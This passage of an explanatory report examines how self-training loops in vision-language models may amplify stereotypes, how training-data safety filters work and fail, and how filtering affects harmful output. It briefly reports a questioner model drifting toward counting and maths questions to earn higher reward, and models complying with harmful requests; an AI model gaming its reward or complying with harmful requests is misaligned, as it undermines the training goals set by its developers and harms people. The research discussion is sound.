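4. Therefore the lean grows with each round.

Take the nurse-or-doctor photos again, and suppose each of the model's answers is "nurse" with a probability of ⅔. If it answers nine times independently, the majority is "nurse" whenever at least five answers are:

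P = Σ C(9, k) × (⅔)^k × (⅓)^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9, which is 16,832 ÷ 19,683, or 85.5%

If the retrained model matches those labels, it outputs "nurse" 85.5% of the time. The same calculation gives 99.5% for the second round's labels.

This arithmetic also explains why the loops can work. If the model answers a counting question correctly two thirds of the time, voting raises the accuracy of the label to 85.5%. The vote strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers, whether that preference is good or bad.

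The reward can shift the model's answers more than the calculation assumes. As in the feedback loop, always saying "nurse" scores better than giving each answer in proportion to its odds (0.855 per answer against about 0.75), so a model trained for long enough would say "nurse" 100% of the time. In practice, small training steps and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model slow this shift.

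VisPlay also slows this effect by keeping only questions with 25% to 75% agreement. With nine answers per question, it keeps questions where the majority is five or six and drops those where it is larger. The table shows the same calculation with and without this rule, again assuming that each new model matches its labels.

| Round | "Nurse" labels, every question kept | "Nurse" labels, with the rule | Questions that pass the rule |
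|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 77.8% | 61% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 90.7% | 32% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 98.6% | 4% |

The rule slows the growth, and by the third round it has removed almost all of these photos from training. By then the model outputs "nurse" about nine times in ten, and the rule does not lower that rate.

### How well the premises hold

The starting model is very probably biased. Vision-language models of this kind show stereotypes in other tests, and their training data contain the skews that audits found in LAION. But the training loop can strengthen a bias about people only if its questions are about people. EvoLMM's charts and geometry figures provide little opportunity for such questions, and many of VisPlay's images are similar.

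On ordinary web photos, however, VisPlay's reward would favour questions that invite stereotypes. If two thirds of the answers to a question are "nurse", the questioner gets a reward of 0.67, while a question about a clearly visible red car gets it no reward. *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran a related loop on photos of this kind, drawn at random from LAION.

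Questioners may not keep writing such questions, though. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that without correction, their questioner drifted towards counting and mathematics, where it could more easily earn a high reward for difficulty. That narrows what the model learns, but it might also mean fewer questions about people's jobs.

The loop rewards agreement by design, and there is evidence that this narrows a model's answers. In *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), Wu, Shi and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on geometry problems and similar material. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 25.0% to as much as 27.5%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right fell from 66% to 58%. The model became more consistent but lost some correct answers it used to find occasionally. Training with true labels also lowered the ten-attempt score, to 63%,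 so reinforcement learning itself causes part of the narrowing.

EvoLMM's graded reward is gentler, since a minority answer still earns something. It doesn't remove the push, because the majority answer earns more.

The image does provide some outside facts. If a person's badge reads "Dr", most of the model's answers may be "doctor". But nothing checks the majority answer against the badge, and an ambiguous photo has no badge to check.

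Majority votes are often wrong even when the image contains the answer. Heakl and colleagues asked people to check answers to 500 generated questions about photos, charts, diagrams and infographics. Majority voting was wrong on 24% of the labels it kept, and a judge model was wrong on 18% of the labels it kept.

Labels also get less accurate as the loop runs. Their estimated accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, and from 64.5% to 37.5% over five rounds in Video-Zero. Both estimates use another AI model as the reference and a small sample, 200 images in one case and 200 questions in the other.

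This decline happened because the questions were getting harder, not because the models were getting worse. On VisPlay's first set of questions, accuracy rose from 39% before training to 49% after three rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels partly explain why the gains level off in later rounds.

When Xu's team ran their loop without checking the questions, the share that were both valid and correctly answered fell below 10%. Some questions made no sense, and others had little to do with the image. In one version, where the two copies took turns more often, the solver's average test score rose from 48.2 to 50.4 and then dropped to 44.9.

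A high error rate is still not evidence of social bias. If a model sometimes counts too many mugs and sometimes too few, its errors partly cancel out, but repeated training can reinforce a stereotype because its errors go in one direction. None of these papers reports whether the wrong labels for women, or for Black people, consistently err in one direction, which researchers would need to know to distinguish bias from random error.

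### Has anyone measured social bias in these loops?

None of the seven papers discussed here measures social bias in its main tests, which cover mathematics, charts, science, general image understanding, visual illusions and the timing of events. A model could score higher on all of these tests while becoming more likely to repeat gender stereotypes, such as labelling women in scrubs as nurses.

Only one of the papers, by Deng and colleagues, clearly warns about the problem. They write that learning from a model's own data risks "reinforcing or amplifying biases and hallucinations" from pretraining, and that such behaviour may be harder to trace without people involved. Wu and colleagues also say that agreement may reflect a model's "systematic biases", which long training can amplify, but their example is a wrong answer to a reasoning problem. Thawakar and colleagues report that updating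 all of a model's weights made it overfit "early biases", by which they mean tendencies formed early in training, not attitudes to social groups.

The conclusion that the bias grows is therefore a prediction. The theory of data feedback loops sets no limit on drift when people supply no new labels, so it allows the bias to grow but doesn't show that it does. The closest measurement comes from a text loop without questions or votes, in which a small language model's gender gap widened as it trained on biographies it had written.

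Researchers could test this directly with little effort by showing a model the same few hundred ambiguous photos before the loop and after each round, and counting how often it answers "nurse". They would need to vary the apparent gender of the people in the photos and allow "can't tell" as an answer.

### Would the remedies catch a stereotype?

Researchers have tried several ways to keep models that write and grade their own questions from learning wrong answers. Most of these methods get a second judgment from the same model or a copy of it. This works better for errors such as miscounting the mugs in an image than for stereotypes, because the second judgment can reflect the same stereotype.

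Wu's team add a judge, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each answer and its reasoning. An answer's reward is its share of the votes multiplied by a factor that depends on the judge's score. This worked better than majority voting in their tests, scoring 30.9% on the mathematics test against 27.5%. But the factor stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so the judge can overturn a majority only when that majority is smaller than 60%. If two thirds of the answers say "nurse", "nurse" gets a reward of at least 0.53 and "doctor" at most 0.40, even if the judge scores "doctor" much higher. The judge is also unlikely to score "doctor" higher, since it has the starting model's bias towards "nurse".

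The LAION experiment used a different check, which hides either the question or the answer and asks the model to restore it from the image and the other half. The score is

S = √(similarity of the two questions × similarity of the two answers)

and training uses the 20% of pairs with the highest scores. This filter can remove nonsense, because a muddled answer gives few clues to its question. People who reviewed a sample preferred the kept pairs only modestly, giving them a score of 89 against 83 for the discarded ones, while GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, scored them 85 and 60. A stereotype could pass easily, since "What is the woman's job?" and "She is a nurse" are each easy to guess from the other. The true answer, "She is an anaesthetist", might be harder to restore and so more likely to be discarded.

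RISE uses a "quality supervisor" to check whether a question is clear, concerns the image and can be answered from the image alone, and then whether the majority answer is correct. With the supervisor, the loop that had collapsed to 44.9 reached 51.7. Requiring that questions be answerable from the image alone could help reduce stereotyping, because a supervisor that applied the rule correctly would reject any question about the job of someone whose job isn't visible. However, the supervisor has the same weights as the current solver. If the solver treats scrubs and a woman's face as enough to identify a nurse, the supervisor probably will too, and it will grow more confident as the solver does. Models that select their own training data have the same problem.

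To stop the questions from narrowing, Xu and colleagues also reward the questioner for neglected skills. If *n* is the number of recent questions of one type and *n̄* the average over all types, the bonus is proportional to

max((n̄ − n) ÷ n̄, 0)

A question type with half the average number of questions gets half the maximum bonus, and a type above the average gets none. The bonus raised the average score from 51.7 to 52.3. The six types are kinds of task, such as logical reasoning and counting, so the bonus doesn't balance social groups. A version that counted groups could make the model write as many questions about women as about men, but the model could still answer "doctor" for the men and "nurse" for the women.

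Computing answers instead of voting on them changes the loop more than any other remedy. Heakl and colleagues use a model, called the parser, to turn each image into a structured record. For a photo, the record lists up to ten objects with their names, visible attributes, positions and relations to one another. A fixed program then writes a question from the record and works out the answer, for example by counting the entries named "mug". Before the question enters training, the model does a separate yes-or-no check on each fact behind the answer.

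The table applies the human reviewers' error rates to the number of questions each method kept out of 500.

| How the answer was chosen | Questions kept | Right, about | Wrong, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 460 | 351 | 109 |
| Judge model | 454 | 373 | 81 |
| Computed from checked facts | 380 | 359 | 21 |

Computing the answers yields about as many correct labels as voting does, but far fewer wrong ones. Training on the computed answers raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 59.2 to 62.4, and to about 63.1 after three rounds.

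A stereotype can enter before the program runs, though. If the parser records a woman in scrubs as "nurse", the program can generate the question "Is there a nurse to the left of the bed?" and correctly compute "yes" from a record that may be false. The checker, which is the same model as the parser, then has to determine whether the person is a nurse.

Heakl's team tested whether the checker approves whatever the parser writes. It rejected 244 of 247 claims that they had falsified by changing a number or a label. They also had four other models grade the parser's claims. Of the claims the checker had accepted, at least two of these models rejected 27% of those about arrows in diagrams, but none of those stating that an object was present. This is good evidence that the checker is right about mugs and chairs, but it would be weaker evidence for a claim that someone is a nurse, because models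 trained on similar web data may all make the same assumption.

One of the method's filters could catch some stereotypes. The model tries to answer each question four times without seeing the image, and the filter drops the question if more than half of the guesses match the computed answer. "What is the job of the woman in scrubs?" would probably be dropped if the computed answer were "nurse", because the wording suggests it. If the computed answer were "surgeon", the question would probably stay, which might even weaken the stereotype. "What is the job of the person on the left?" passes because its wording doesn't suggest an answer, and the model makes its assumption only when it sees the person. Video-Zero's comparison of answers with and without the video also misses stereotypes that depend on seeing the person.

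In the chart records, the parser can leave an illegible number blank, and the program skips it. A similar option would help in the photo records, which have no way to leave a job blank when it isn't visible. The parser can write "person" instead of "nurse", but its training favours descriptions that the checker confirms, and a checker with the same bias as the parser would confirm both words.

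## How filters find harmful content, and how often they are wrong

A model that checks its own training data tends to repeat its own mistakes. Filters that run before training can use outside evidence, such as a list of pornographic sites or a catalogue of known illegal images, but they still miss some harmful items and wrongly remove some acceptable ones, which are called false positives.

### Blocklists

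The filter that needs the least computation is a blocklist, which removes a page or image if its address or text contains a listed name or word. Aubin and colleagues used one to keep stock photos out of MONET, their open image collection, dropping 2.42 million images whose addresses contained names such as "dreamstime" or "shutterstock". Most of the photos from two of the listed sites had no watermark, so a filter that checked only the picture would probably have missed many of them. But the blocklist can't catch a stock photo that someone has copied to a personal blog, and a list of pornographic sites similarly misses images copied to other sites.

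Word lists filter text by spelling, regardless of meaning. A list that includes "rape" removes court reports and advice for victims along with threats, and it misses a cruel joke that contains none of the listed words.

Simple rules can also fail on kinds of text that their designers didn't have in mind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of a widely used set of quality rules on technical web pages that the language model's developers had decided to keep. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of three fields (mathematics, code and science), about 1.8 trillion tokens altogether. These rules target junk rather than harmful content, but a filter based on a list of sexual words could wrongly remove medical pages in a similar way.

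### Fingerprints of known images

Software can find known illegal images by checking their fingerprints against a catalogue, as Thiel's team did with LAION-5B. Perceptual fingerprints can match even after small changes to a picture. Aubin and colleagues explain how one perceptual method works, though they used it to find duplicates, not illegal images:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
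2. Break it down into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine, and keep the 64 broadest.
3. Write 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and 0 for each of the others.

Two pictures match if their 64-digit fingerprints differ in no more than a chosen number of places. Resized or recompressed copies still match, but flipping, cropping or recolouring a picture can prevent a match. The method also produces false matches. Pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug had almost the same fingerprint because each showed a small object on a plain background.

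Allowing more differences between fingerprints catches more altered copies, but it also makes false matches much more likely. About 680,000 possible fingerprints differ from any given one in at most four places, and about 5.1 billion differ in at most eight. Real pictures often share layouts, so false matches are more common than you would expect from these counts alone.

The MONET team also used a neural network trained to recognise copies, which can detect them even when they are flipped or cropped. But it wrongly matched two unrelated bar charts made from the same template, scoring their similarity at 0.92 when anything above 0.75 counted as a copy.

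Neither method can find an illegal image that nobody has catalogued.

### Classifiers, similarity scores and judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what, say, explicit images tend to look like, and can then flag new ones. It scores each image, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. The images it wrongly flags tend to resemble explicit ones. Among the images that scored just above the threshold of one detector used for MONET, many were only mildly explicit or entirely safe, and the nudity was typically in sculptures and paintings.

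Models such as CLIP can give each image and caption a similarity score, which measures how well they match. LAION used these scores to discard poorly matched pairs, and developers often keep only the best matches, such as the top 30%. This removes photos with irrelevant captions, but a pornographic photo with an accurate caption can score very well.

The score also depends on what the scoring model has learned. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's CLIP does poorly on things that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. A correct caption about a recent event may therefore get a low score and be filtered out.

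A judge model can follow a written policy and take context into account, so it has a better chance of telling a threat from a news report about one. But running a large model on billions of items is expensive, so developers can instead use the judge to label a sample, then train a small, fast classifier on those labels.

Reflection AI used a judge model to rate the quality of several hundred thousand web documents, then trained a small classifier on these pseudo-labels. The company tested the classifier on a small set of tricky pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. Given one good page and one bad one, the classifier scored the good page higher about 91% of the time. Two popular open classifiers did so 65% and 52% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The test was hard on them because it consisted of difficult cases and one of the two was built to find educational pages,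 not good writing in general. Still, a developer who relied on either would probably lose some good writing about sex or violence. The small classifier also learns any prejudice in the judge's labels.

The company removed explicit content from Beam's training text as well, but it gives no error rates for that filter.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful items and removes more harmless ones. Two figures describe the result. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Precision depends on how common the harmful items are:

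precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *r* is recall, *b* is the share of all items that are harmful, and *f* is the share of harmless items that the filter flags.

Reflection AI published all the figures needed for the formula, though for a filter that detects scanning errors rather than harmful content. The filter finds scanned pages where the text-reading software got stuck repeating itself. It caught 92.0% of the faulty pages and flagged only 0.06% of the clean ones, with a precision of 89.5%. The formula implies that about one page in 180 was faulty. If faulty pages had been ten times rarer, the same filter would have had a precision of about 46%, so most of its flags would have been wrong.

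Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires finding the items that the filter missed. When faulty pages are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate recall well. The company therefore checked extra pages of the kinds most likely to be faulty, then gave each of these less weight in the totals to correct for this.

### A full pipeline: MONET

MONET shows how developers combine these filters. Aubin and colleagues started with about 2.9 billion images, nearly all from two web collections, LAION and COYO. They first removed small images and those a classifier scored as unattractive. This cut the two collections to about 91 million images, a drop of over 95% before any of the team's own safety checks. They added images from smaller collections and AI-generated images, then removed some duplicates, leaving a pool of 121.1 million.

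| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Drop LAION images missing from the safer Re-LAION release | 1.29 million | 119.8 million |
| Drop images flagged by any of three explicit-content detectors | 1.19 million | 118.6 million |
| Drop remaining duplicates | 7.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Drop small images, stock photos and watermarked images | 7.6 million | 103.8 million |

LAION found 2,236 links to suspected abuse material in its whole dataset, so known abuse images can make up only a tiny part of the 1.29 million. The rest were presumably explicit or otherwise unsafe.

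Suppose a filter drops every image that any of three detectors flags. If each detector misses 20% of explicit images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated, the filter would miss only 0.8% of the explicit images (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) but wrongly drop about 3% of the harmless ones. In practice it would probably miss more than 0.8%, because when one detector misses an image, the others are more likely to miss it too.

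The team chose this rule to catch more harmful content, accepting that it would also produce more false positives. One detector, Falcon, gives only a yes or no, so they couldn't adjust its threshold. Many of the images it rejected were not clearly explicit. The team doesn't report how many of the 1.19 million were harmless.

Evidence about what the filters missed is also thin. The team took a few explicit images, looked through the 100 most similar images left in the pool, and found nothing harmful. This is a better test than checking random images, but it gives little evidence about harmful images that don't resemble the examples. According to the dataset's documentation, the filters have imperfect recall, and people haven't checked the filters' labels at scale.

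### Amazon's million false alarms

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of public web items for child sexual abuse material before training its models. It flagged 1,098,047 images and videos, removed them, and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Human reviewers later confirmed that 4,376 of them, or 0.4%, were abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other reports.

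A filter that is almost always right can still have a precision of 0.4%. Amazon hasn't published the exact number of items it scanned, so the totals below are assumptions for illustration.

| If Amazon scanned | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Items confirmed as abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 460,000 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 2.3 million |

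With 5 billion items, the filter would have cleared 99.98% of the harmless ones. Its wrong flags would still have outnumbered its right ones by 250 to 1, because harmless items outnumbered confirmed abuse by more than a million to one. A filter with a tenth as many wrong flags would still have produced about 109,000 of them, or 96% of all its flags.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because Amazon also chose a loose threshold. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing cases. The tool compared fingerprints with those of known abuse images. Amazon hasn't said which fingerprinting method it used, but the bee and the coffee mug show how a loose match can go wrong.

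This was a sensible choice for training a model, because losing a million harmless items out of billions makes almost no difference, while keeping an abuse image is a serious failure. The false alarms caused more trouble for the people who received the reports. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) explains that the reporting form had a single checkbox for anything involving generative AI, so reports of old images found in training data looked the same as reports of new images made by AI. As a result, the public had a badly mistaken idea for months of how much abuse material AI was producing.

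Nobody knows how many abuse images the scan missed. Reviewers looked only at flagged items, and the scan searched for known material, so it could not find images that weren't in the catalogue. Checking random unflagged items would be impractical for something this rare. Checking near misses, as Reflection AI did with its scanned pages, could reveal altered copies of known images but not new ones.

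In April 2026, Amazon (2026) wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that it had added further filtering steps, which "substantially reduce the false positive rate", but it gave no new figures. If these steps only discard flags from the first scan, they can't find anything that scan missed, and they might discard some real cases.

### What video adds

Checking every frame of a large video collection would take too much computation, so filters usually check a sample. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes at most one frame per second. At that rate, LAION-BVD, a collection of 80 million videos, would yield nearly 49 billion frames. Other systems take far fewer. If a filter took 12 frames from each of these videos, which last ten minutes on average, it would sample one frame about every 50 seconds. A five-second scene would have roughly a one in ten chance of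 appearing in the sample.

To save computing, SAFELENS first checks each video quickly with a small classifier and short descriptions of the frames. A slower model reasons about the video in detail only if the result is uncertain. This works as long as the quick check gives an uncertain result for the hard cases, because a harmful video that looks plainly innocent in the quick check is never examined further.

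A video filter needs to check the sound as well as the frames, and even then it may miss harm that comes from how the parts are combined. For example, a shot of people crossing a border and a shot of rats are each harmless, but cutting from one to the other insults the people by comparing them to rats.

In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test around such videos. They used AI models to plan and generate clips whose parts were each harmless, and people checked the results. They also collected 178 real examples from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. One group of volunteers then watched whole videos, while another saw only the separate parts in shuffled order.

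| Harmful videos | Judged harmful when whole | Judged harmful in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, with harm spread across scenes | 96.25% | 2.50% |
| Generated, with harm from sound and picture together | 98.13% | 4.38% |
| Collected from social media | 93.75% | 6.25% |

The figures on the right are low partly because the team kept only videos whose parts looked harmless, so the study doesn't show how common such videos are. Still, any judge, however good, would miss nearly all of these videos if it assessed their parts separately.

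Developers often cut videos into clips before filtering, as NVIDIA did, so a filter can miss harm that only appears across several clips. This may do little damage if the model also trains on separate clips, because no training example contains the whole harmful sequence. A model that trains on long videos needs a filter that checks the whole sequence.

Wang and colleagues then gave whole videos to AI models. For the generated videos with harm spread across scenes, the table shows how many each model caught, first with a general instruction to look for harm and then with a written policy.

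| Model | General instruction | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |

These figures understate how many videos a filter would remove, because a model got credit only if another model also approved its reasoning, and a filter can remove the right video even when its reasoning is wrong. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. But every model in the study caught less than 45%, and the leading models caught at most 36% of the real videos.

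The models' accuracy rose as they were shown more frames, up to eight, but going from eight to 64 changed it by at most 1.7 percentage points. The models apparently had enough frames but failed to combine the information in them. Training on videos with written explanations of the harm raised detection by more than 60 points for the largest models, without more false alarms. Detection also rose sharply on the real videos, which suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of generated clips.

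Some videos are harmful only to viewers who know something the video doesn't show, such as what a gesture means in one community. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this kind of knowledge with multiple-choice questions about 1,379 harmful videos. Models received 12 frames and a transcript of each video. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly answered 96.0% of questions about visible or audible evidence, but 65.8% of those that required outside knowledge. Trained annotators who knew the test's policy scored 98.9% and 96.2% respectively, though ordinary viewers might do worse. Every video was harmful, so the scores don't show how often a model would flag a harmless one.

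Wang's team included harmless videos on similarly sensitive subjects. With the general instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly classified 97.1% of the generated harmless videos. It should wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary videos, because few of them touch on violence or politics. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of a collection the size of LAION-BVD, that would be 800,000 videos.

Better video filters need well-labelled examples, which are scarce. The SafeWatch dataset has two million videos, but software made most of the labels, and Nahin and colleagues found several wrong ones in a random sample. They kept only the examples that improved a model's answers on a separate set of videos. This left 48,000, which is more than a third of what they could get but only 2.4% of the full dataset, because just 6.5% of SafeWatch is public.

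### When a model filters its own data

Most similarity filters depend on a model that someone else has already trained, often on private data. In self-filtering, the model being trained selects its own data. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with a CLIP model:

1. Train the model for a while on the full dataset.
2. Use it to score how well each image matches its caption, and select the top 30%.
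3. Add a second copy of the selected pairs to the full dataset, so that they come up twice as often.
4. Continue training on this mixture, then go back to step 2.

The model may select whatever agrees with what it has already learned. Suppose 1,000 photos are captioned "nurse" and 100 of them show men. A model that associates nurses with women gives the photos of men lower scores, so the 300 photos it selects might include only 15 of men. If it then trained only on those 300, the share showing men would fall from 10% to 5%, and its next selection could include an even smaller share.

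Mixing the selection with the full dataset limits the damage. In this example, men would make up 115 of 1,300 photos, or 8.8%. Even if the model stopped selecting photos of men, their share couldn't fall below 7.7%, because every round starts from the full dataset. Mixing also gives the model another chance to learn from pairs it found too difficult early on, which are hard to tell apart from pairs with wrong captions.

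The team compared several mixtures on a set of 11.5 million pairs, with the same amount of training for each.

| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Only pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| Everything, plus a second copy of those pairs | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Everything, plus pairs the model selects as it trains | 9.6% | 19.2% |
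| Everything, plus the final self-selected pairs from the start | 9.9% | 19.7% |

Training only on selected pairs was worse than not filtering. The mixtures did best, but their lead in the average score was smaller than the margin of error of about one point. The gains on ImageNet were small but clear. All the scores were low because the models and datasets were small. The team reported no test of gender stereotypes, so the nurse example remains a prediction.

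Mixing the full dataset back in is also unsuitable for harmful content. It works for photos with irrelevant captions because a few of them do little harm, but it would restore every abusive image that a filter had removed. Self-filtering could even make some explicit photos more common, since one with an accurate caption would score well and appear twice as often. A developer who wanted to use mixing would have to run the safety filters first and treat what passed them as the full dataset.

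## How much filtering reduces harmful output

To measure how much filtering reduces a model's harmful output, researchers have to train the same model several times, changing only the share of harmful content in its training data. Comparing commercial models can't isolate this effect, because they differ in much more than their data. A filter's recall and precision describe its effect on the dataset, not on the model's output.

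### One image model, seven training sets

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, studied how unsafe training images affect an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters. They used LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, to label 7.94 million images under a policy with nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate and weapons, and it flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%). The team removed the flagged images to make a clean set, and added extra copies of them to make sets with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images. They also built smaller sets to separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number.

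Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts designed to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard then classified the images for safety.

| Images in the set | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting copies | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
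| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The rate of unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe images in the training set rather than their number. Two of the sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the rate was 20.6% where they made up 1.2% of the set and 26.2% where they made up 9.6%. With the share held at 1.2%, shrinking the set from 7.9 million images to 1 million made no clear difference. The rate did rise with only 100,000 images, perhaps because training on so little data makes a model worse in general.

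All seven models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a larger share of unsafe images in their training set were also shown unsafe images more often. To separate these effects, the team trained another model for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe images, so that it was shown about as many as the 1.2% model. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8% in the second half of training, while the 1.2% model scored 20.0% on the same 4,000 prompts. This is a single run and the gap is small, but the result fits the idea that the rate depends on the share of unsafe images rather than how many the model is shown.

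In the same run, the clean model, trained with every unsafe image removed, scored 15.6% on those prompts, an improvement of 4.4 points. Removing only half of the unsafe images, as an imperfect filter might, improved the score by 1.6 points, a little over a third as much. If that pattern holds elsewhere, removing the unsafe images that a filter finds last helps more than removing the ones it finds first.

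Filtering reduced unsafe output only for adversarial prompts. With harmless prompts, every model's unsafe output was between 0.5% and 1.5%, with no trend. With adversarial prompts, it was 18.3% for the model trained on filtered images, 22.8% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and 29.2% when 9.6% were. Friedrich and colleagues credit filtering with a reduction of about 10 points, or 35%, but their baseline is the training set with 5% unsafe images. Compared with the original set, which had 1.2%, filtering removed about a fifth of the unsafe output.

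The team found no measurable loss from filtering, as all the models scored about the same on standard measures of image quality and of how well pictures match their prompts.

### The claim of 17-fold amplification

Friedrich and colleagues describe the step from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification. The ratio is correct but misleading, because the model produced 16.6% unsafe output even when trained on no unsafe images, which would make the same ratio infinite. The unsafe images added only about 4 percentage points.

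The ratio also depends on the prompts. With harmless prompts, 0.9% of the 1.2% model's images were unsafe, less than the share in its training data. The ratio is based on prompts written to provoke unsafe images, but the training captions were not written to do that, so the mismatch between prompts and captions is worse than in the Stable Diffusion study.

A small amount of unsafe data had a large effect for its size. The first 1.2% added about 4 percentage points of unsafe output, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. The team then trained the clean model and the 1.2% model five times each with different random seeds and generated five batches of images from every copy. The difference was still about 4 points, with average unsafe output of 17.7% for the clean model and 21.8% for the 1.2% model. Individual results for the clean model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so a single pair of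 runs could have been badly misleading.

### Why the cleanest model still made unsafe images

Unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed explain little of the 16.6% unsafe output. The team built a stricter set, keeping an image only if LlavaGuard and three other classifiers all labelled it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, but 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe.

The use of synthetic training images doesn't explain it either. All the images in the main experiment came from the generators FLUX and Midjourney, so they might have carried over some tendency of those systems. But when the team trained a model on 1.5 million real images from MONET, filtered with LlavaGuard, unsafe output rose to 23.1%. The team didn't train a matching model on unfiltered real images, so the 4-point benefit of filtering was measured only on synthetic images, and its size for web photos is unknown.

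Friedrich and colleagues rule out these explanations and suggest that the model combines things it learned from safe images. For example, a model that has seen people, knives and red paint in harmless pictures may be able to draw a stabbing. A filter could prevent that only by removing the harmless pictures too.

Some of the 16.6% may also be images the judge wrongly flagged as unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, the clean model scored between 29% and 34%, about the same as the 1.2% model at that stage. Its images were still crude, and the team noticed elsewhere that visual artefacts can make the judge flag an image. With the other three classifiers, the finished clean model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. It was the safest of the models trained on the full-size sets under all four classifiers, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

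Replacing the text encoder, the part of the system that turns the prompt into numbers, reduced unsafe output more than filtering did. With CLIP as the encoder, filtering reduced unsafe output from 18.5% to 14.7%. Replacing CLIP with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to suppress unsafe concepts, reduced it to 13.0% without filtering. Doing both reduced it to 9.6%.

### What later training undid

Developers almost always train a model further before releasing it, so Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive images. Unsafe output rose in every model, even though the four classifiers had judged all of the images safe.

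| Unsafe share in the original training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

The cleanest model's rate rose the most among these four. Its lead over the 1.2% model shrank from 4 points to 1.3, a gap small enough to be chance given how much the clean model's results varied between runs. It kept most of its lead over the 9.6% model.

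The fine-tuning images can't have taught the models what unsafe pictures look like. Friedrich and colleagues think this training made the output more realistic, so more of what the adversarial prompts asked for became recognisable. If so, the original models looked safe partly because they were less able to depict what the prompts asked for.

### Filtered text and harmful requests

Filtering a language model's data can make the model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had AI models score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text. All the models then received the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and were finally trained on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after all this training.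 From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests it complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus riskier text, rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus "moral education" texts | 20.0% |
| Plus harm markers and a special way of choosing words | 8.4% |

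Training only on the safest text raised compliance by 5 points. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model not learning how to respond to harmful material, since it had never seen any. The strict filter may instead have removed so much history, medicine and crime reporting that the model understood requests less well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The improvements came from text that the team added. For instance, the team turned the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. It turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, then rewrote these dialogues as educational articles. The team credits the articles with the largest gain, but by its own figures they added 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues.

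The refusals closely resemble what the test measures. Llama 3.1, which generated the new texts, had also already been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the smaller models may partly have copied its behaviour. The study is good evidence that adding examples of good conduct to pretraining data helps, but not that filtering alone does.

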